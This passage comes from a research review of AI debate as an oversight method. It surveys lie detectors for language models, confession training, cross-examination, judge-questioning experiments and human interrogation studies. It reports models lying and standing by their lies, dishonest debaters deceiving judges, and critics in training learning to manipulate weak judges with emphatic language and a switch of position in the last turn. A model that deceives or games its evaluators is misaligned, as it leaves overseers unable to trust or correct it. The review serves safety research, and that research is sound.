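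Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot play such games properly. Suppose the word could still be "jazz" or "fizz", and the guesser asks whether it contains the letter A. The correct answer is "yes" if the word is "jazz" and "no" if it is "fizz". The model's input is the same in both cases, so its chance of saying "yes" is also the same, and it cannot be right in both.

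The proof establishes less than claimed, because a model that picked "jazz" in every game would answer perfectly. It rules out only a model that might be holding either word after the same conversation. Always picking "jazz" would spoil hangman, but debate requires something similar of an honest debater, which should give "the whole roof" the same meaning whenever the preceding text is the same.

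The researchers then gave the models a private memory. In one version, the model kept all its hidden reasoning from earlier turns. In another, it kept private notes, usually under 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which it rewrote after every turn. The table gives the percentage of games each model passed.

| Model | Hangman, visible text only | Hangman, reasoning kept | Hangman, private notes | Diagnosis, visible text only | Diagnosis, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, private notes |
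|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Four memory systems, which retrieve facts from past conversations, did not help in hangman, where they scored between 0 and 14 per cent. They store what the participants wrote, and the model had never written down its secret word. Qwen3 32B's low scores in the diagnosis game may have a separate cause, since it tended to name the illness in its replies, which counted as a failure.

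Hidden reasoning can also produce the right answer without any memory. Huang and colleagues asked models to choose four numbers silently, then follow instructions for copying, moving and removing them that always leave two identical numbers. Models that answered without written reasoning succeeded at most 26 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering, succeeded 100 and 96.7 per cent of the time. But such a model can invent the four numbers while reasoning and work through the steps then, so its success does not show that it had numbers in mind earlier.

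A designer of debates has to decide whether copies of a debater should receive its hidden reasoning along with the visible text. Copies of an honest debater might give conflicting answers without that reasoning, even if the debater had worked out exactly what it meant. Sharing the reasoning should make the copies more consistent, whether the debater is honest or not. But it would also give them a shared secret that could keep the opponent from predicting dishonest answers, so the opponent would probably need to see the reasoning too, even if the judge does not.

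### One model cross-examines another

Questions can expose a model's false answer if it conflicts with other things the model says, even if they don't reveal a choice the model made earlier. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LM vs LM*, using models now several generations old. One model made a claim, and a second, the examiner, questioned it and then judged whether the claim was correct. In two of the three pairings, the same model played both parts with different instructions. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average, including follow-ups.

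In one example, the first model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answered Hymenaeus. The examiner repeated a question in different words in about half of the 96 examinations that the researchers read closely. In other questions, it asked what would follow if a claim were true, split the claim into parts or asked for evidence.

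The table compares the results of having ChatGPT cross-examine its own claims with those of simply asking it whether it was sure, on four sets of factual questions. The researchers ran each cross-examination three times and took the majority result.

| Question set | Claims that were false | False claims caught by "Are you sure?" | False claims caught by cross-examination | Rejected claims that were false, under cross-examination |
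|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 25.2% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 17.9% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 29.1% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 35.7% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

Cross-examination clearly beat the direct question here, but the gain was less clear for the weaker LLaMA-7B, with ChatGPT as examiner. Cohen and colleagues judge methods mainly by F1, a score that combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were correct. About 75 per cent of LLaMA's claims on PopQA were false, so an examiner that rejected every claim would have scored about 86, higher than the 82.5 for cross-examination. Cross-examination was still more useful, because 88 per cent of the claims it rejected were false.

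Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the method's success. For GPT-3, however, they measure the large drop without follow-ups against the majority verdict of three examinations. Compared with a single examination, leaving out the follow-ups made little difference to the share of false claims caught on three of the four question sets. It also led the examiner to reject more true claims. Repeating the examination seems to have helped at least as much as asking follow-up questions.

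The method fails when wrong answers support one another. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, and it said eight again when the examiner asked for the number. An octahedron has six corners and eight faces. In about 80 per cent of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one wrong answer to its questions. The examiner could not recognise those answers as wrong, as one would expect when the same model played both roles.

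None of the examined models faced a penalty for giving up a claim. The model that had named Hera could then answer "Hymenaeus", but a debater would lose by doing so. Cohen and colleagues also asked models to invent false claims, and ChatGPT rejected between 87 and 99 per cent of its own. Many of these were easy to reject, such as the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica, and again nobody asked the model to defend them.

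### Questions unrelated to the lie

A model that has lied on purpose, by contrast, tends to stand by its answer. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model gets the same question right under ordinary conditions. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie in response to factual questions and then asked it about its answers. It stood by its lies more than 80 per cent of the time, although they had not told it to do so, and more than 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned privately before answering. It never admitted lying when they asked, "Did you just lie?"

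They therefore looked for lies without asking about them. Their detector uses 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, none of which depends on what the lie was about:

- Half mention lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie.
- Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia.
- Fourteen have no definite answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. Some are nonsense.

The researchers asked each question separately, resetting the conversation each time to the point just after the suspected lie. This is the same as questioning independent copies of a debater. A simple statistical model then used the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the earlier answer was a lie. The researchers had trained the model on 70 per cent of a set of 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers, and kept the rest for testing.

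The detector's success rate is how often it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The rate was over 99 per cent for GPT-3.5's lies about new topics, and 88 and 80 per cent for two other prompted models, Alpaca and Vicuna. It was 76 per cent in role-play where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When a model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, the rate was 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the bare answers raised this to 74 per cent.

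When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it does not simply detect false statements. A debater that sincerely defends a wrong answer would therefore probably pass.

The detector picks up something closer to a disposition to go on lying. Its scores correlated with how often the model lied in later answers, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.96. It raised false alarms when a model had instructions to lie but had not lied yet, and it missed lies when the model had instructions to be truthful from then on. This is a problem for debate because a dishonest debater may tell one important lie in an otherwise accurate case.

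A judge would also find this evidence hard to use. If a debater says that the survey covered the east wing, and its answer to a nonsense question suggests that it is lying, the judge has learned nothing about the survey. The opponent also cannot explain why the answer is suspicious, because even Pacchiardi and colleagues do not fully understand why the questions work.

### Newer lie detectors

Later tests have been less encouraging. Liars' Bench is a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The lies vary in what they are about and why the model tells them. Liars' Bench tested three kinds of detector, according to a summary titled *Literature Review*. One used another model as a judge, one examined the speaker's internal activity, and one asked the speaker to evaluate its own answer. All three generalized poorly from one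 kind of lie to another.

This may be because detectors often learn from lies that researchers supplied to a model, which may differ from the lies it would tell on its own. To test this, researchers at Anthropic got open models to produce their own lies in 12 settings. They also point out that a lie detector assesses only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, such a detector would find no lie in the engineer's report of nine successful load tests, which omits the three failures.

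A more basic difficulty is knowing whether a model believes what it says. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many models trained to lie for lie-detection experiments can't be verified to believe the opposite of what they say. A detector that doesn't flag their statements as lies may therefore be correct. To address this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 reasoning models and used the models' written reasoning to confirm what they believed. Detectors did better on lies requested in a prompt as the models became more capable. Every detector that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on lies produced by training.

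A dishonest debater resembles the trained liars more than the prompted ones, because training rewards it for winning with a false answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues detected lies by models they had trained, scoring at least 94 per cent on each of four versions of GPT-3. But they had trained those models on dialogues between one speaker who always tells the truth and another who always lies, then had the models answer as the liar, so the models had a general disposition to lie that could be detected. The detector's earlier success is less reassuring the more selectively a debater lies.

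Researchers are still trying to build better detectors. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a month-long competition in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to beat the best existing ones on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to change how a model answers when asked about a lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making dishonest models tell the truth. Prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception worked best.

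Confession training is a more specific version of the idea. After the model answers, the developer asks it for a separate report on whether the answer was false or misleading, and rewards the report only for accuracy. If the report doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, a model that has lied gains nothing by hiding the lie.

Training a debater to confess could help with obfuscated arguments, because the debater might admit that its argument contains an error even though it could not say where.

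But a debater in an ordinary debate has a strong incentive not to confess, because a judge who hears the confession will rule against it. During training, the developer would have to keep confessions from the judge and use them for something else, such as deciding which debates to investigate. The developer would also need cases where the truth is already known, to tell accurate confessions from inaccurate ones. It is uncertain whether the habit of confessing would carry over to the questions debate is meant for, which are those nobody can check.

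### Telling the causes of inconsistency apart

Suppose copies of a debater disagree about whether the survey covered the east wing. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Models can also respond to small changes in wording, and the opponent may have worded its questions differently. Neither of these causes involves dishonesty, but the copies may also disagree because the debater is dishonestly defending a claim it believes is false and hasn't settled on a story.

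| Study | Random sampling | Wording | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, number guessing | Repeats each question 200 times | Uses one wording | Gives no reason to lie |
| Baldelli and colleagues | Uses the same sampling with and without private notes | Uses a standard question | Gives no reason to lie |
| Cohen and colleagues | Repeats the examination three times | Mixes rephrased questions with new ones | Gives no reason to defend a false claim |
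| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Takes the most likely answer | Uses the same 48 questions throughout | Compares lies with honest answers and honest mistakes |

Only Pacchiardi and colleagues can separate dishonesty from the other two causes, because they removed random variation, kept the questions the same and compared liars with honest speakers. Cohen and colleagues cannot tell whether a contradiction came from chance, a new wording or ignorance, but this hardly matters for their purpose of finding false claims.

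Baldelli and colleagues identify another cause, the loss of an earlier choice. GPT-OSS 120B passed 12 per cent of hangman games without private notes and 98 per cent with them. The models' answers were equally subject to chance in both cases, so random sampling can explain little of its original failure.

A similar experiment on debaters would be fairly simple. The researchers could ask ten copies of the debater whether the survey covered the east wing and another ten whether it left the wing out. If nine of the first ten say "yes" and one says "no", chance is enough to explain the disagreement. If nine in each group say "yes", the debater is probably agreeing with whatever the question suggests. To find out how much dishonesty adds to the inconsistency, the researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions when it is defending the right answer.

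A model that stands by its lies more than 80 per cent of the time could well contradict itself less often than an honest model that reconsiders its answer whenever someone questions it, so the difference in consistency might not favour the honest debater.

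## Experiments with judges who ask questions

When a debater stands by a false answer, a judge can still ask it for a quotation, a date or an explanation. Researchers have let judges do this in debate and in consultancy, where one side argues without an opponent. Most of these experiments used science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. No one in these experiments questioned independent copies of a debater, which is the mechanism Barnes and colleagues proposed, so they test only the judge's own questions. The closest thing to a test of copies is Pacchiardi and colleagues' lie detector, which involved neither an opponent nor a judge.

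### People questioning people

Between February and August 2023, Michael and colleagues had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the others belonged to the research team. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted verbatim quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge could then ask questions. After that, the judge either gave a final verdict or accepted a small penalty to continue.

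Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 78 to 90 per cent for debate and 65 to 83 per cent for consultancy. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and slightly less certain than that p-value indicates because some debates shared a story or question.

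Judges could ask questions in both arrangements, so the ten-point difference measures the effect of adding an opponent, and the experiment cannot show the effect of the questions. The researchers had earlier piloted debates without any input from the judge. Judges were sometimes left with basic confusions that nobody addressed, and honest debaters tended to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. These problems are a reason to let judges speak, but the researchers report no accuracy figures for the pilot.

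Judges struggled to question consultants effectively. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultancies also took longer, averaging four rounds compared with 2.7 for debates. The scoring rule rewarded confidence in the right answer and penalised extra rounds. Under this rule, the average judge of a consultancy would have scored higher by declaring the two answers equally likely at the start and stopping there.

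The participants discussed their mistakes in regular feedback sessions and worked out some tactics. Asking a consultant for evidence on the other side often failed, because a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none. If an honest consultant gives that reply 95 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 90 per cent, a judge who was 50 per cent confident that the consultant was honest should be only 51 per cent confident after hearing it.

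Asking for something the consultant had not chosen was more useful. Judges asked for the text on either side of a quotation, or for a passage at a particular place in the story. They also described how the story might go if the other answer were right and asked the consultant to disprove that version, which gave a dishonest consultant more chances to expose a lie.

These requests work best when the judge has some idea where to look. A consultant could quote up to 500 characters per turn, about 1/55 of an average story. If one short passage settles the question, a judge who asks for four quotes of that length at random has about a 7 per cent chance of finding it.

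One debate shows how much an opposing debater can help the judge. The judge had to decide why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the first round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70 per cent chance. The judge twice asked the dishonest debater for the whole passage about the sale and got only pieces of it. But the judge also asked the honest debater how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and was given the sentence in which Pashkov leaves their invoice in a stolen car. By the end, the judge gave the right answer a 99 per cent chance.

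The question worked because the person answering it had the evidence and wanted the judge to see it. In a consultancy on the same story, the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and the judge believed it.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies, not a significant difference. They did better when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it was defending the right one (74 per cent). When asked to summarise the whole story, GPT-4 sometimes gave away the right answer, which no competent human liar would do. The judges' success in those cases is better evidence of how badly GPT-4 lied in 2023 than of how well questioning works.

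### Questions that did not improve on reading

Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions from the judge. They used stories from the same collection, but the debaters were language models. For the main test, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, then used the model again to pick the most persuasive one. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions about the stories.

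The people judged four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who asked questions along the way | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | The person judging | The same person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | The person judging | The same person |

People were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies, compared with 60 per cent of the time without any help. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048). They were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, which surprised Khan and colleagues because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are least sure about.

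Questions could have raised or lowered accuracy by several points without the experiment detecting it. Each arrangement received roughly the same number of judgements, about 238. With that many, an accuracy of 88 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 84 to 92 per cent, and the difference between two such figures is uncertain by about six points either way. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same people judged many debates and several people judged each question.

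Judges also had only two chances to ask questions, because the debates lasted three rounds. The limit stayed at 150 words per speech, so answering a question left a debater fewer words for its own evidence. A good question might be worth that loss, but a poor one would make the debate less informative.

Another possible explanation is that judges who had not read the story could hardly ask for a sentence they did not know existed. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67 per cent of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the matter. It had failed to address the judge's questions in only 5 per cent, though that figure includes debates without questions.

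In 74 per cent of failed consultancies, by contrast, the judge could not extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant would quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid those that contradicted it. When questions turned up no contradicting evidence, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none to find.

The table also shows that GPT-4-Turbo asked questions in "static" consultancy. Khan and colleagues were therefore comparing a machine's questions with a person's when they found no significant difference between the two versions of consultancy. They did not measure consultancy without questions in this test.

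Language models judged correctly 76 per cent of the time in debate and 54 per cent in consultancy, less often than people did. On a larger set of 400 questions, letting GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters made the verdicts less accurate, whichever model acted as judge, but more rounds of consultancy improved accuracy. Khan and colleagues suggest that a model defers less to a consultant as the questions accumulate, though extra rounds also reveal more of the story.

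All of this relied on software that checked whether quotations were genuine. Model judges became less accurate when the researchers removed quotations and left only argument. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not find out. Asking a debater what happens after a quoted sentence is therefore useful only if the judge can trust the text the debater quotes in reply.

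### A result that few people retested

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments in 2024, covering nine tasks with 128 questions each. They left out debates in which the judge asks questions, citing Khan and colleagues' result as the reason. Their judges, all language models, did question the consultant, and debate still produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks.

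One of their side experiments gives indirect evidence about the value of judges' questions. They cut both debate and consultancy from three rounds to one and saw no significant effect on accuracy. A judge who sees only one round cannot use a consultant's replies, so the questions probably made little difference on these tasks. This conflicts with Khan and colleagues' finding that extra rounds of consultancy helped, though the two teams used different models and tasks.

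*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested letting the judge ask questions between rounds. It found no significant effect on accuracy in experiments with a Qwen model and dropped the questions for simplicity. This agrees with the earlier result, but the experiments were preliminary and only briefly reported, so the case against judges' questions still depends mainly on one experiment with 47 questions.

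Other work has focused on making consultancy a fairer comparison with debate. In consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, included a version in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. This separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. They also found that training models to win debates made judges about four percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade had no such effect.

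### Weak judges in code, logic and mathematics

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information, but may be as intelligent as the debaters. People who oversee advanced systems may see all the relevant material and still be unable to work out the answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation with programming tasks, visual logic puzzles and mathematics problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, and another instance of it acted as critic. The judge, a weaker model from the same family, saw the whole problem but asked no questions before deciding whether the solution was correct.

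The critic was free to agree with the solution. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and nobody criticised it, and a baseline in which the judge saw only the solution.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when debate replaced consultancy. Its last three columns use macro-F1, the average of how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge would score 1.

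| Task | Debater and judge | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
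| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, and was clearly better than the solution alone in four. A judge can do worse with consultancy than with no discussion, because hearing a solution defended makes the judge more likely to accept it. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate beat consultancy there only because one-sided advocacy misled the judge.

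A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. The researchers responded with the accuracy figures in the table. They also calculated that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random guessing at each judge's usual rate of saying "correct" would produce a difference of about 0.01, compared with the 0.14 they observed.

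### The floor under a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only judges above some level of capability. Below that level, judges summarised the critic's argument without checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Older results are consistent with this. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became a worse judge when debates went beyond two rounds.

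The floor does not depend simply on whether the judge could solve the problem. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone but gained a great deal from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52 per cent of the programming tasks and gained nothing. The percentages come from different tasks and are not directly comparable, but a judge evidently can benefit from criticism of a solution it could not have found.

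How the judge used the criticism seems to matter more. The researchers read samples of the judges' reasoning behind correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had checked the solution for itself. In the three pairings where debate helped on code or logic, judges nearly always checked the solution themselves when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge on code did so 82 per cent of the time in consultancy but only 31 per cent in debate, perhaps because it relied on the critic's opinion instead.

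The critic also has to know something the judge does not. In the two pairings that failed on code, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis because that part of the work included only five pairings.

Even the successful judges may have been relying on the critic. The larger Qwen pair's judge reached the right verdict 87.5 per cent of the time when the critic was right, but only 46.6 per cent of the time when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since those are the ones a good critic gets wrong. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often agreed with the critic without checking, even though they had told it to verify everything for itself.

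This limits what the experiments can show about dishonesty. Nobody assigned the critic a false position, so the judge usually did well to follow it. The commenter objected that such a protocol is a grader with extra steps rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers accept that it is not adversarial. A judge that follows a well-meaning critic 90 per cent of the time could do very badly against a critic rewarded for misleading it.

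Later speeches hardly changed the verdicts either. In the pairings where debate helped on code and logic, judges who saw only the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts. If rebuttals matter so little, questions asked after the opening may not matter much either, at least when the judge can already see everything relevant. For example, if the critic names a faulty line of code in the opening, the judge can check it at once.

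### Training against a judge

A judge that does well with ordinary debaters may do badly with debaters that have learned in training what persuades it. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where the judge asked no questions, adding a critic made it harder for the solver to fool the judge.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of some catastrophic and irrefutable flaw. The word limit that curbed this manipulation may also have cut off some longer, valid criticisms.

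Judge hacking also appeared in a smaller set of training runs on competition mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both solver and critic, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model judged them, again without asking questions. The solver became more accurate than it did without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. The main results come from a single random seed, so another run might go differently.

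In the version with four turns, the critic found a subtler strategy. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Both statements were in the transcript, so the inconsistency was visible without cross-examining a copy, but the weak judge still tended to side with the critic. An earlier answer does not usefully bind a debater unless the judge penalizes the debater for contradicting it.

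A judge allowed to ask one more question could have asked the critic which line was wrong and why it had changed its mind. That would at least remove the advantage of speaking last. But it would also give the critic another chance to persuade a judge it had already learned to manipulate, so it is unclear whether training would go better. Guan and Hou's attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate does not settle this, because their models learned too little to exploit anyone.

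### What successful interviewers know

Psychologists have studied the questioning of human liars for decades. People who watch or listen without asking questions distinguish lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, according to Bond and DePaulo's review *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006).

Asking more questions does not help much by itself. *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (Levine and McCornack, 2001) discusses a series of experiments in which follow-up questions left accuracy about the same but made the questioner more inclined to believe the speaker. A liar who answers smoothly appears to have passed a test. Asking follow-up questions would leave an AI judge with the same tendency worse off.

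The choice of question can greatly affect how accurately observers detect deception. Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010), in *Increasing Deception Detection Accuracy with Strategic Questioning*, used interviews with people who had or had not cheated. Observers were right 44 per cent of the time when the interviewer asked about the speaker's background, and 68 per cent when the interviewer asked about the possible cheating. The observers had no special training, so the improvement came from what the questions drew out.

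Expert interviewers did better still in a later experiment on cheating. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) report that one expert judged all 33 people correctly. They repeated the experiment with five other experts, who were right in 97.8 per cent of 89 interviews. Students who watched recordings of the interviews were right 79 per cent of the time in the original experiment and 94 per cent in the replication. The replication is impressive, though the same research group carried it out.

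These experts had advantages that a weak judge may lack. They knew the possible offence and how someone could have committed it, so they could recognise an account that did not fit. They could also seek confessions. People may confess out of guilt or in the hope of leniency, but a debater trained to win has no reason to.

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested a way to detect lies with unanticipated questions that did not require the interviewer to know the truth. They separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. The liars had usually prepared for questions about what they did, but not about where things were in the room. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80 per cent of people by comparing the partners' answers, and asking the partners to draw the restaurant worked particularly well.

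This is the closest human equivalent to questioning independent copies of a debater, though copies are more likely than two people to invent the same details. Also, only the honest partners had a memory of the room, but when a debate is about a document that all the copies have read, honest and dishonest copies have equally good access to it. An unexpected question may still catch copies that have settled on a false claim but not on its details, if the details they invent vary enough.

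In strategic use of evidence, by contrast, the interviewer has evidence and delays revealing it. The interviewer first asks for a full account, then asks questions that a truthful person would answer by mentioning the evidence. A guilty person often denies or leaves out what the evidence will show. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had police trainees interview people about a mock theft. Trainees who had learned the technique were right 85.4 per cent of the time, against 56.1 per cent for those who had not.

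Both groups of trainees had the same case file, but the trained group got more from it because their suspects had to commit to an account before learning what the interviewer could prove. Without the file, the technique would have been useless, since the interviewer would have had nothing to check the suspect's account against.

An opponent in the warehouse debate could do the same with the building permit. It could ask the dishonest debater whether the east wing was standing when the engineer made the survey, and show the permit only after the debater said yes. A judge who had never seen the permit could ask the same question, but would learn only that the debater was willing to give that answer.
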